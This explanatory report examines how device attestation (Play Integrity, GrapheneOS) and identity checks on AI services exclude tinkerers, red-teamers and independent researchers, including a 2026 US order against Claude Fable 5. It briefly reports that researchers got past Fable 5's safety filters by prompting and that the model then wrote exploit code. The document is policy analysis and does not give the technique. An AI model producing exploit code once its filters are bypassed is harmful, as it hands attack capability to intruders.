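# Attestation and identity checks on AI use: which independent researchers they exclude, and which exceptions work

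## What attestation proves, and who cannot pass it

Attestation is signed evidence about the state of a device, program or organisation, which a service uses to decide whether to grant access. Engineers call that service the relying party. Banks require attestation from a customer's phone before moving money. AI companies have begun to ask people for similar proof of who they are, whom they work for and how they secure their equipment. Most people pass these checks without noticing, but some cannot because their work requires an altered phone, requests that look like attacks, or a name other than the one on their passport.

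ASN Bank customers in the Netherlands met such a check in October 2026 while using GrapheneOS, a security-hardened phone operating system built from Android's open-source code. After an update, the bank's app still opened and showed their accounts, but it often blocked payments through Wero, the European system that is replacing the usual Dutch way of paying online. A notice in the app said that the phone or the installation did not meet the bank's security requirements. The evidence comes from user reports collected in *Wero payments and Play Integrity checks in the Dutch ASN Bank app* (2026), and some users with the same version reported paying without trouble. One user traced the failure to Play Integrity, a Google service that lets an app check the phone and system it runs on. *App compatibility with GrapheneOS* explains that GrapheneOS fails the stricter levels of that check because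 Google has not certified it.

In replies that customers reposted, the bank said its reason was that alternative systems bypass or replace the security protections built into mainstream ones. GrapheneOS's developers say their system keeps all of Android's protections and adds more.

### The exchange, step by step

The common vocabulary comes from Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, a 2023 document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that writes the internet's technical standards. They call the device the attester and the party that examines its evidence the verifier. A typical exchange runs like this:

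1. The verifier sends the device a random number that nobody could have predicted, known as a challenge or nonce. The device has to sign this number together with its answer, so an attacker cannot replay an answer recorded last week.
2. The device reports measurements of its software, many of which it took when it last started. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader (the program that loads the operating system) before handing over to it, and the bootloader does the same for the system's core. On Android the record includes a fingerprint of the key that verifies the operating system, and the date of its last security patch.
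3. A key inside protected hardware signs the measurements and the challenge. The phone's owner must not be able to extract or alter this key, or the owner could forge the evidence.
4. The verifier follows the signature back to a root of trust, meaning a key or component whose word it accepts without further proof and from which the other checks follow. On most Android phones that is a key belonging to Google. Android Developers' *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*, Google's own instructions, tells app makers to do this on a separate server, since a compromised phone might approve itself, and to confirm that nobody has revoked any key in the chain. The verifier then compares the measurements with a list of "known-good values".
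5. The relying party applies its own policy to the result. It can grant full access, refuse, or allow some things and not others, as ASN did. Until it has a valid result, it treats the device as non-compliant.

One company can fill several of these roles. A bank that reads Android's hardware attestation directly is its own verifier and keeps its own list. If the bank uses Play Integrity instead, Google does the verifying, returns a verdict, and decides which systems can get which verdict.

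The Dutch dispute is about this choice. The European Payments Initiative, which operates Wero, told one user that hardware attestation can prove where a key is stored but cannot verify the app or the running operating system, and that its fraud models therefore need Play Integrity. GrapheneOS's *Attestation compatibility guide* says that the hardware interface does cover the firmware, operating system and app, and that Play Integrity's strictest level is built on it. Google's Android Developers documentation supports GrapheneOS on the operating system, describing attestation as a verifiable statement to outside parties about "the booted state of the device". Perhaps the payment operator meant that hardware attestation cannot check the system while it is running, but Play Integrity has that gap too. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) describes both Play Integrity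 and Apple's equivalent, App Attest, as measuring software only when it loads and leaving it unchecked afterwards. The operator's remaining argument is that Play Integrity bundles several signals into one convenient token, which is true but does not show that hardware attestation fails to cover the app or operating system.

In remote attestation, the exchange just described, a server that the owner does not control refuses an altered phone, but the phone still starts and makes calls as before. Secure Boot works entirely inside the machine. At start-up, it lets a computer run only software signed by an accepted key, without needing to notify anyone outside. An owner who can add a key to the machine can get past Secure Boot, but adding a key does not help with attestation because the list used for attestation is on somebody else's server.

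With copy protection, a film or game arrives encrypted, and the seller releases the decryption key only to a player it accepts. The seller can require attestation before releasing the key. Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer that sells devices containing a machine-learning model and wants to hide the model's details from attackers, "potentially the customer themselves". The device must attest before it receives the model or the key to unlock it.

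Some refusals don't involve attestation. In *Chase UK app is blocking GrapheneOS users now*, House_Wins reports a message from the bank's app saying that the device was not allowed. The cause was a conflict between the app's anti-tampering code and one of GrapheneOS's hardening features, which the developers fixed in their next release. A designer who counts refusals has to separate such faults from refusals caused by policy.

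### Matching a list and deserving trust

A successful attestation shows that a system matches an entry on an approved list, not that the system is secure or that the person holding it is honest. The standard includes this caveat when it refers to systems in a good state "for some value of 'good'". It also distinguishes trust, which is a choice one party makes, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the other party.

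A listed system can be weak. According to Google, a valid certificate chain shows that a key sits in hardware "that Google believes to be secure" and has the properties the certificate describes. Keys also leak from older phones, though Google says that receiving keys remotely prevents this on newer ones. Google typically revokes a leaked key within several days of discovering it, but sometimes takes longer, partly because revocation can affect many legitimate users' phones. Until then, whoever holds the key can sign false statements that pass verification. GrapheneOS reports that some cheap models shipped with broken hardware attestation and still pass Play Integrity.

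Attestation can also go out of date. *I-HITL* (2026), which describes a system for approving sensitive actions by phone, calls it "only a snapshot of device state at verification time". If an attacker takes over the core of the operating system after the phone has enrolled, the earlier attestation stays valid. On Android, requesting a new Play Integrity verdict with every approval limits the period in which a takeover could go undetected to the time since the phone last started. On an iPhone, that period goes back to enrolment.

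A system missing from the list can still be secure. GrapheneOS publishes the fingerprints of its keys so that banks can add them, and it includes only phones that still get proper security updates. Its developers contrast this with Revolut, a financial app that some GrapheneOS users could not log into in August 2026. *GrapheneOS isn't pulling any punches in its beef with Revolut* (Horne, 2026) reports that the app still supported Android 9, a system from 2018. This account comes mostly from GrapheneOS, and Revolut had no comment on the allegations. The developers also say the app looks for signs of GrapheneOS in particular, which may not be attestation. Still, it is hard to see what threat a bank would prevent by preferring Android 9 to GrapheneOS.

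GrapheneOS concludes that these apps enforce Google's business interests, since certification comes with a licence for Google's own apps, but this goes further than the evidence. The payments operator told a customer that it focuses on the most widely used platforms and accepts that some people will be left out, which sounds more like saving effort than loyalty to Google. Either way, customers need a certified device, and the licence that comes with certification does not make a device more secure.

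### Why services check anyway

The checks still serve a purpose, because criminals do alter software. *Virtualization-based Penetration Testing Study for Detecting Accessibility Abuse Vulnerabilities in Banking Apps* (2026) examines FjordPhantom, malware that wraps a banking app in a virtual environment. The study also notes that users commonly switch off Google's malware scanner to run repackaged apps that bypass the anti-cheat systems of mobile games or the copy protection of streaming services. A service that learns only that software has been altered cannot distinguish these people from someone who removed advertising software for privacy. If most of the altered copies it sees come from thieves and cheats, the service may consider it reasonable to refuse them all.

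GrapheneOS objects to who is on the list, not to attestation itself. It recommends hardware attestation, which it considers stronger than what banks use now because the only practical way around it is to break into the protected key store.

The worry with capable AI models is misuse. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) calls cybersecurity "inherently dual use", meaning that whatever helps a defender find and repair a flaw also helps an intruder exploit it. The company therefore blocks most such work on its generally available models with safety classifiers, which are automatic filters that read requests or answers and stop those that look dangerous. But a defender and an intruder may send the same request, and its text cannot show which of them sent it, so the company asks for evidence about the sender.

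### Documents in place of keys

In an identity check, a person or organisation proves who they are, usually with an official document, selfie or business registration. The device exchange follows the same pattern because engineers borrowed from identity checks when they designed it. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the citizen is the attester, the passport office is the verifier and the immigration desk is the relying party.

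According to *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic asks individual users for a physical, government-issued photo document and sometimes a live selfie. The root of trust here is the issuing government. The selfie serves roughly the same purpose as the random challenge, since it ties an old document to a person who is present now. Anthropic accepts passports, driving licences and national identity cards, but not scans, digital licences, student cards or employee badges.

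Employers and security practices are checked in a similar way. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which relaxes the filters for approved security professionals, asks organisations for a legal name, address and registration number. Depending on the access requested, it may also ask for an ISO 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 report, both common outside audits of a company's security, or for the professional qualifications of the organisation's testers. For other requirements, such as running background checks or controlling staff devices, the organisation's own attestation is enough. Phone attestation does not normally rely on unverified statements like these, because each layer of the phone's software verifies the next.

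The same limit applies to identity checks and audits. A passport establishes a name and a face, and an audit report establishes that an auditor found certain controls in place, but neither establishes what the applicant will do. A security researcher at AppSec Santa (2026) described being blocked by Claude in the morning and approved that afternoon after verifying under their own name, though their skill and intentions had presumably not changed.

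A relying party may have to enforce a rule about nationality without holding any evidence of it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) recounts that on 12 June 2026 the US government ordered that no foreign national, inside or outside the country, should have access to two of the company's models. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic complied by shutting off both models for everybody, including Americans. It objected that the bypass method behind the order did not justify recalling a model with hundreds of millions of users, as Martin (2026) reported in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*. According to eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*, the company could not sort users by nationality in real time. Its ordinary identity check would not have solved the problem,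 since a driving licence usually doesn't show citizenship. By October a successor, Fable 5.1, was on general release.

### Four kinds of work that fail the check

A tinkerer is someone who alters a device or program they use, for learning, repair, privacy or preference. Any list that accepts only unaltered systems therefore excludes tinkerers by definition. How much this affects them depends on the alternatives. GrapheneOS users cannot pay by phone with Google Wallet. Users in Europe, Australia and Japan have substitutes, but those in North America have few. About 35% of GrapheneOS users live in North America, according to *GrapheneOS calls out Google over the shortage of Google Wallet alternatives* (Keverenge, 2026).

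Red-teamers attack a system in good faith to find its failures. They may have an ordinary phone and a valid passport and still fail, because their requests look like attacks and more or less are. Someone testing whether a flaw is real, for example, has to write code that exploits it. Anthropic warns that even approved users may be blocked from work their approval allows.

An independent researcher studies a system without being employed or chosen by the company that makes it. Many AI safety researchers work this way, and they most need the freedom to publish findings the company may dislike. That freedom is less secure when the company decides who gets access. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. This is a reasonable rule for stopping malicious users, but an uncomfortable one for researchers who criticize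 the company. Some researchers also work under pseudonyms. Anthropic wants the name on an applicant's evidence to match the person it is verifying, so a researcher who has published discoveries under a pseudonym for ten years must either reveal their identity as the author or apply without that record.

Open-source auditors inspect published code or model weights and report what they find. Weights are the trained parameters of an AI model, and an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. Auditors need a copy they can take apart, change and run again. Attestation can obstruct them in two ways. A program that an auditor rebuilds from published code lacks the vendor's signature, so a service that expects the signature will reject it. And if a manufacturer releases its model only into protected hardware, even the device's buyer cannot inspect the model.

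These groups overlap, since many auditors own an altered phone, but they need different exceptions, meaning rules, devices, programmes or laws that let legitimate users through a check they would otherwise fail. A bank could make an exception by adding GrapheneOS's keys to the list it accepts. A vetted access programme gives applicants who pass a review fewer restrictions on a model. A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith research from lawsuits, account bans or both. Accepting more keys would not help a red-teamer blocked by a classifier, and a promise not to sue would not give an auditor access to a model's weights.

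## Identifying what an AI provider requires users to prove

A user usually meets a requirement as a single prompt, such as a request for a photo of a passport. Different companies may have made the decisions behind that prompt, and any one of those decisions can shut a person out. Five steps separate them:

1. State the claim as a sentence that is either true or false of a user, such as "this person is over 18" or "this company exists and this employee may act for it". Providers are often vaguer. OpenAI, in *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, explains only that it sometimes needs documents to make sure users are eligible for its services, which could refer to age, country, an earlier ban or something else.
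2. Find out who issues the proof, and whether the proof contains the claim. A document that proves someone's age may not prove their nationality.
3. Find out who examines the proof and what they pass on. A contractor that sees a passport could send the provider everything on it, or only the fact that the holder is an adult.
4. Find out what a user loses by failing. It may be one feature or the whole account, and some providers allow another attempt while others do not.
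5. Find out who hears an appeal, and whether that person can see the evidence and change the result.

It then helps to estimate how many people could truthfully make the claim but cannot prove it, since an exception has to reach these people.

### Checks on ChatGPT and Claude accounts

The table applies the five steps to four checks. Its entries on organisations come from OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, and those on Claude come from Anthropic's help page on identity checks. The entries on age come from *AI巨头收紧身份验证* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu. Persona is a company that checks identity documents for other businesses.

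| Check | Claim | Source of the proof | Who checks | Result of failing | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age on ChatGPT | The user is an adult | OpenAI's prediction from behaviour, then a government document and a selfie | OpenAI, then Persona | A restricted mode for teenagers | The document check corrects a wrong prediction |
| Eligibility for OpenAI's services | The user is eligible, on unspecified grounds | A government | Not stated | Not stated | OpenAI makes no exceptions |
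| Identity on Claude | The person matches a document | A government | Persona, for Anthropic | More attempts, then a help form | Anthropic's Safeguards team reviews bans |
| Organisations using OpenAI's models | The organisation exists and the person may act for it | Business or tax records, plus the person's own document | OpenAI | The organisation keeps the access it already had | Only if OpenAI's notice offers one |

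ChatGPT's age check starts without a document. Huxiu reports that since January 2026, OpenAI has used a model to estimate whether someone is under 18 from the account's age, its active hours and how its owner uses it. OpenAI moves likely minors to the restricted mode without notifying them. An adult misjudged by the model can show Persona a document and a live selfie. Persona then tells OpenAI only that the person is an adult, which reveals much less than a full identity check would. This option might suit a researcher who opens a new account for each experiment, since a new account gives the age model little history to judge by.

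Anthropic can ask for more, and it is harder to predict when it will. Its privacy policy changed on 8 July 2026 to allow for document checks. A company spokesperson said the change affects only a small subset of users, whose accounts the company has flagged but not banned, and gives them a way to appeal (SC Media, *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users*, 2026). Anthropic's help page covers more occasions, including access to certain capabilities and routine integrity checks. The help page is the safer guide because the spokesperson was describing only one use of the policy.

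A user can pass the identity check and still lose the account. In October 2026, several Russian passport holders reported that Anthropic had suspended their accounts after they completed the check. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) describes one of them, a paying subscriber living in New Zealand on a four-year visa. Anthropic supports Claude in New Zealand, and its published guidance does not list Russian citizenship as a reason for suspension. Nobody has confirmed that nationality was the cause. A user in Georgia shared an unauthenticated message that cited "a large number of signals" of policy violations and said that staff had reviewed them.

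So the suspensions could be based on where the user lives, which state issued the passport, or how the account had been used. A suspended subscriber who does not know the reason cannot know whether to send a visa, a different document or an explanation of past requests. The subscriber can still appeal to Anthropic, which can look at the records Persona holds when reviewing the appeal. Anthropic's Safeguards team can also investigate the ban.

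Country limits create confusion between residence and nationality whenever the two differ. OpenAI requires a document from a country or territory it supports, but it accepts residence permits and employment authorisation cards, which foreigners can get from the country where they live. A provider that wants to restrict where people use its model should accept documents like these. If it accepts only passports, it turns a rule about location into one about nationality, possibly without meaning to.

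### Checks on developers and their software

OpenAI has checked organisations since April 2025. Biometric Update, in *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), described a process that gave developers access to OpenAI's more advanced models if they showed a government document. Each document could verify one organisation every 90 days. Huxiu repeated the 90-day limit in June 2026. The current rule on OpenAI's help page is simpler and looks stricter. An individual can verify only one account or organisation, and trying to verify more may lead to a block. According to Huxiu, the limit works against people who collect accounts in bulk and resell access. It also means that a researcher who works for a university and runs a small nonprofit can verify only one of them.

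A mistake in submitting a document can leave an organisation unable to verify with OpenAI. A developer posting on OpenAI's forum as ryanlldridge submitted a screen capture instead of the required photo of the physical document. OpenAI rejected it, and the settings page then showed that verification was not available to the organisation. According to a forum reply, an organisation can become ineligible to try again after a rejection. OpenAI says that nobody can manually override a result and that it gives no further details about individual decisions. Anthropic allows several attempts and then has staff look at the case.

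A developer who passes an identity check may still lack access, because some models need a separate review and approval for one product or workspace does not necessarily carry over to another. A count of the researchers a check admits should therefore include only those who can use the model, since a settings page may show others as verified.

A provider can also restrict which program connects to its model, for instance by accepting a subscriber's login only from its own app. Users must then prove what software they are using, which the usual credentials can't do. A login or an API key (the secret string that identifies a developer's account to the service) shows only whose account is in use, so an altered program can present the same key. The provider has to guess the program from the pattern of traffic or demand device attestation, as banks do. Tinkerers who write their own interface and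 auditors whose test scripts send thousands of requests fail such a check, even if they have already proved who they are. A practical exception would let them connect with a paid API key under their verified name.

### The order against Fable 5

The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models required a proof that nobody was equipped to check. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with unusually strict safety filters. It released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Amazon researchers found a way to get past Fable 5's filters by prompting, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities. In one case, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

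Anthropic received the directive barring foreign nationals from both models at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, names US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick as the sender. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department had sent the directive (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

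Users would have had to prove that they were not foreign nationals. A US passport would have proved it, but many Americans do not have one, and the driving licences that Anthropic otherwise accepts would not have been enough. Users who failed would lose both models, and Anthropic could not exempt them from a government order. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, it could be sure of complying only by refusing everyone.

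A little arithmetic gives the size of the effect. Suppose a rule bars a share *b* of users, and a share *p* of the remaining users can prove in time that they are permitted. If the provider must refuse anyone without proof, it refuses

*b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *p*)

of all users. On 12 June *p* was effectively zero, which makes the total 100% whatever the value of *b*. A good check does not remove the problem when the rule is narrow. To take invented figures, if a rule bars 1% of users and 90% of the others can prove they are permitted, the provider refuses 10.9%. That is about ten permitted users for every one the rule was meant to stop. A rule that the provider cannot check at the required precision excludes far more people than it names.

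There are a few ways to reduce this. A delay of some weeks would have allowed *p* to rise, since Anthropic could have readmitted customers as they produced passports. The government could have accepted reasonable efforts instead of certainty, though this would have let some foreign nationals through. Or it could have changed the claim to one that somebody could check, roughly as it did on 26 June when it approved Mythos 5's return to a set of US organisations. Checking an organisation against a list is much easier than establishing every user's nationality, but a researcher who works alone has no obvious place on such a list.

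The controls ended on 30 June. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that they lasted 18 days. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, first through Anthropic's own products and later through other companies' cloud services. Glasswing partners outside the approved set, including those abroad, had to wait while Anthropic negotiated with the government about Mythos 5.

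The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. The commitments Anthropic published include earlier government access to new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic also added a filter against Amazon's technique. The filter blocks more harmless coding requests too, so part of the burden moved from people excluded by nationality to people who make unusual requests.

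The order also affected Anthropic's customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and the businesses that use their models to consider whether they need internal controls on the nationality of users. If an employer adopts such controls, its foreign staff may have to prove their nationality before they can use a model that the provider has already made available to the company.

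### Reasons for the order, and objections

According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern, and officials described the evidence only verbally. The best statement of the government's case comes from *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a US research nonprofit. It points out that Anthropic itself had judged Mythos 5 too dangerous for public release because of its cyberattack capabilities. Fable 5 was the same model behind filters. If users could easily get past the filters, the public had something close to the model that Anthropic was withholding, and people would expect a government to step in if another technology posed a risk of that size.

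The argument depends on how much the bypass exposed, and the published evidence suggests it exposed little. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every other model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, some of them from competitors, so anyone who has Amazon's report can repeat the test. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

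Even if the bypass had been serious, nationality would have been an odd thing to check, because Amazon's prompts work equally well for Americans, who can also commit cyberattacks or pass the results abroad. Export controls regulate what reaches foreigners, so a government that uses them will end up with a rule about foreigners whether or not foreigners are the main danger. The full suspension did deal with the bypass, but it happened only because Anthropic could not apply the order as written.

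Some critics suspected another motive. In Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a commentator suggests that officials were not seriously alarmed and were continuing a feud with Anthropic over the military use of its models. The left-leaning Center for American Progress also describes that dispute in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, but concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The feud cannot be the whole explanation, because within two weeks the government had also asked Anthropic's main competitor to hold back a model.

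RUSI's objection does not depend on motive. It accepts there are reasonable arguments for giving users different levels of access, but asks who sets the levels, "on what published criteria, and with what recourse". It also notes that allied countries learned from the order that they could lose a leading model overnight. Anthropic's position is fairly close to RUSI's. It thinks a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

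### Government selection of who receives new models

The rules that followed have not met that standard. They start from an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, ten days before the directive. The order set up a "voluntary framework" for reviewing new AI models and, according to the Center for AI Safety's summary, asked companies to give them to the government 30 days before general release. A classified threshold determines which models it covers, according to RUSI. By its express terms, the order creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security argues that it could hardly have created one, because it cites no statute authorising one.

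In practice, companies have waited for permission. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, OpenAI said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". OpenAI released the model broadly after the administration gave what press reports called a green light on 8 July. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), written on the day of the limited release, concluded that the voluntary programme had turned out to be involuntary pre-approval. The Center for American Progress, which shares few of that group's politics, calls the arrangement effectively licensing.

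By mid-July the government had reportedly moved from delaying a release to choosing the recipients. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), a reprint of CNBC's reporting, cites two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was deciding which companies and other bodies could have the newest models. Anthropic had previously made that choice through Glasswing, and OpenAI through a similar programme called Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the partner lists for both programmes now need government approval, but relies on the same two people. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve AI releases by private companies, but the government could still control who gets a model first while letting the company set the release date.

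The administration finished the review framework in early August and did not publish it. Three sources told Axios, for *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), that only participating companies would see the details. The secrecy matters most to those outside the large laboratories:

- Smaller AI companies complained, in Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), that they could not read rules that may decide who gets a head start.
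- Open-source developers were largely absent from the preview of the framework, Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, and a coalition from left and right has asked for publication.
- Companies hoping to become "trusted partners", who get models before the public does, have had trouble learning how the programme works, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*.

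According to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), the review would exempt lower-cost open models, which would help people who work with published models. Without the plan's text, a developer cannot tell where the cost limit falls or what counts as open.

The five steps answer very few questions about the trusted-partner list. The proof is a place on the list, and an organisation that is not on it waits for the public release. Applicants do not know what claim they must prove to get a place. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objects that the government will not disclose the criteria, the partners' names or the reasoning behind any result. A rejected applicant therefore has no stated reasons to challenge in an appeal.

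Government access does not require this secrecy. RUSI compares the US order with the European Union's AI Act, which also lets the EU's AI Office demand information from model developers and evaluate their models. The office can bring in independent experts to do the evaluation. Its powers are set out in published law, so researchers who want that role can at least read the rules.

The American framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained so on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not establish which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could keep testing bodies outside the United States from seeing a new model before its release.

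## Finding out who fails a device check: the evidence from Android

Google has run a device check for Android apps since 2017, so anyone designing a new check can first look up who fails this one. Google publishes the rules, refused users post complaints, and researchers have counted the apps that contain the check. None of these sources gives the number of people refused, but together they are enough for a rough estimate.

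### What each level of Play Integrity requires

Google's first check, SafetyNet, let an app's server check whether the phone was genuine and unrooted (rooting gives full control of the operating system) and whether the copy of the app was unaltered. Google's software on the phone gathered the evidence, and Google's servers returned a signed result. *AttestLens*, MacDonald and Herwig's study of attestation in Android apps, reports that some app makers verified that result on the phone itself, where an attacker could interfere. Google introduced SafetyNet's successor, Play Integrity, in February 2022 and shut SafetyNet down completely in January 2025.

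Play Integrity reports on the app and the account as well as the phone. For the phone there are three levels, which Google's *Integrity verdicts* defines differently for newer and older versions of Android:

| Level | Android 13 and later | Android 12 and earlier | Who fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | The phone holds an attestation key from Google; its system can be altered or uncertified | The phone passes basic system checks | Most software imitations of a phone |
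| Device | Hardware evidence of a locked bootloader and a certified manufacturer's system | A genuine, certified phone | GrapheneOS, LineageOS, unlocked and rooted phones |
| Strong | The device level, plus security updates within the past year | Hardware evidence that the phone started in an approved state | All of those, plus certified phones on Android 13 or later that lack recent updates |

A locked bootloader starts only a system whose signature it can verify. Owners unlock it to install another system, such as LineageOS. This community-built version of Android is often used on phones whose makers have stopped updating them. GrapheneOS users can relock the bootloader after installation, but their phones still fail the device level because GrapheneOS is not a certified manufacturer's system.

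According to Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices*, a certified phone has passed hundreds of Google's compatibility tests, follows Android's security and permissions model, and shipped with Google's anti-malware suite. A system without Google's software can't meet the last condition, however secure it is.

Since May 2025, all three levels on Android 13 and later have relied on hardware attestation. On older versions, Google relies only partly on hardware evidence and also uses other signals from the device, which makes the test weaker. Google's rules for the two upper levels cover Android 12 and earlier too, although Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026) states that those levels exist only on Android 13 and later.

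### How an app maker chooses

The app maker, not Google, decides whether to refuse a user. By default the result contains either the device label or no label, and the app maker must opt in to see the basic and strong labels.

By default, a fully updated GrapheneOS phone and a phone under an attacker's control both return a blank. Google's explanation of a blank covers signs of attack, a compromised system or an emulator (a program that imitates a phone), but not an intact system that Google has not certified. An app maker who relies on this explanation may therefore mistake every GrapheneOS user for an attacker or a victim of one.

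With the optional labels switched on, an app maker can record results for a few weeks before refusing anybody. The combinations separate most of the groups:

- A phone with the device label but not the strong one is usually a certified phone without recent updates.
- A phone with only the basic label is probably physical, but Google cannot vouch for its system. GrapheneOS, LineageOS and rooted phones can all appear here. So can a phone that an attacker uses as a front for a virtual one.
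- A phone with no label may be an emulator, or may show signs of compromise or of hooking, which means inserting code into a running app to watch or change it.

The record will still have gaps. Play Integrity needs Google's store and background services on the phone, so it gives no useful result for owners who have removed them. On Android 13 and later, Google provides the basic and strong labels only if the user got the app from Google Play. To distinguish GrapheneOS from a rooted phone, the app maker can't rely on the labels and has to read the hardware attestation directly, where GrapheneOS's own keys appear.

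Security researchers will probably fall into the last group, since hooking and emulators are ordinary tools for studying an app. If an auditor rebuilds an app, Google also reports the copy as an unrecognised version, even on an unaltered phone. If an app maker has opted in to activity reports, a test script that requests more than 50 results an hour puts the phone in the highest activity band, which Google suggests may indicate an attack.

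Google recommends that app makers use the levels to vary how they treat devices. It suggests, for example, asking for extra verification on less trusted devices, or grouping players who use them on one game server. Either option burdens an innocent user much less than a refusal would.

### Refusals by Volkswagen and by identity apps

In June 2026, Volkswagen owners who used GrapheneOS began reporting that they could no longer log into the company's app. *GrapheneOS призывает к бунту* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report on the dispute, says they could no longer lock the car remotely, control charging or see the car's location. The lockout also affected two other alternative systems, LineageOS and /e/OS. *Volkswagen blocks custom Android ROM users from VW application* (Holwerda, 2026) quotes the German technology site heise online, which traced the change to Volkswagen's servers.

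According to Consumer Rights Wiki, Volkswagen's support staff told one customer that the app relies on "security-relevant system components and certified Android standards". In July the company told heise online that it was looking into the matter, but that affected users should not expect a reopening soon.

There is a good case for protecting a function that unlocks a car, but it is harder to see why the owner needs a certified phone to read the remaining range or book a service. ASN Bank, by comparison, blocked one kind of payment but still let customers see their accounts. GrapheneOS says Hyundai and Kia used hardware attestation to add support for its system some months before the dispute. If so, Volkswagen could probably do the same, but GrapheneOS is the only source for this claim and was asking Volkswagen owners to leave one-star reviews at the time.

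Some complaints are about apps that broke without the company deciding to exclude anyone. PayPal's app stopped working on GrapheneOS in August 2026, and heise online's *PayPal-App streikt auf GrapheneOS* (2026) blamed faulty tamper protection that users could work around. A list of broken apps therefore overstates how many companies have chosen to exclude users.

Being shut out of a public identity app is more serious because a citizen cannot switch to another government. The European Union's Digital Identity Wallet will let people carry official documents on a phone and prove facts about themselves. In February 2025, users on the project's official code site asked it to remove its Play Integrity requirement. They reported that the requirement excluded phones running LineageOS or GrapheneOS, phones with unlocked bootloaders, and older devices.

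The same dispute has reached several of the wallets built for particular countries or by private vendors:

- In Germany, a developer asked the national wallet's team why it needed Play Integrity when Android's own key attestation was available. The post, *Question regarding Android App Attestation*, quotes the team's documentation as stating that the integrity service "cannot be used without Google Play services".
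- The wallet company iGrant.io told a user of an alternative system to enable Google's services. Its reply, which the user reposted in *What is the way to prove integrity of critical assets*, cites EU rules under which a wallet provider must establish that the phone's hardware and software are intact. The user answered that the law does not require Google's services for this.
- Switzerland, which is outside the EU, first planned to offer its wallet only through Google Play and to use Play Integrity. The Swiss Confederation now acknowledges objections to that plan, including the additional data that the service may collect.

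The user's answer to iGrant.io seems right but incomplete. A duty to verify that a phone is intact does not specify who must verify it, so a wallet provider could accept hardware attestation from systems it has reviewed. The provider would have more work, because it would have to keep its own list of acceptable systems. Waag, a Dutch research organisation, objects to leaving verification to Google and Apple because Europe "risks making society dependent on private companies".

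The EU's age-verification app drew the same complaint in July 2025. Its published plans included device verification through Play Integrity and Apple's equivalent, and *Do not add Google Play Integrity integration* urged the developers to abandon those plans. heise online's *Too much Google* reported that the first Android version relied on Play Integrity, but the project's own notes described it as a feature of future versions.

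The app's developer, Scytales, called the worry premature. Its co-founder Anna Seddigh said that the app is a template and that apps built from it can verify a phone in several ways, including Play Integrity. Key attestation would probably be another, according to Biometric Update's *EU Age Verification app integrity checks won’t depend on Google, Apple*. This answers the claim that Google's service would be compulsory everywhere, but it leaves the choice to whoever adapts the template, so a GrapheneOS user might be able to prove their age in one country and not in another. Denmark and Norway already partly address this problem for their digital identities by letting people without a suitable phone use a separate physical authenticator.

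### How many apps contain the check

MacDonald and Herwig ran the widest survey of these checks. In April 2025 they downloaded 125,421 Android apps from AndroZoo, a research collection at the University of Luxembourg, and searched each file for text that SafetyNet or Play Integrity leaves behind. They first built sample apps to see which traces survive when a developer scrambles the code. The percentages below come from their counts, and an app can fall into more than one category.

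| Category | Apps | Neither check | SafetyNet only | Play Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
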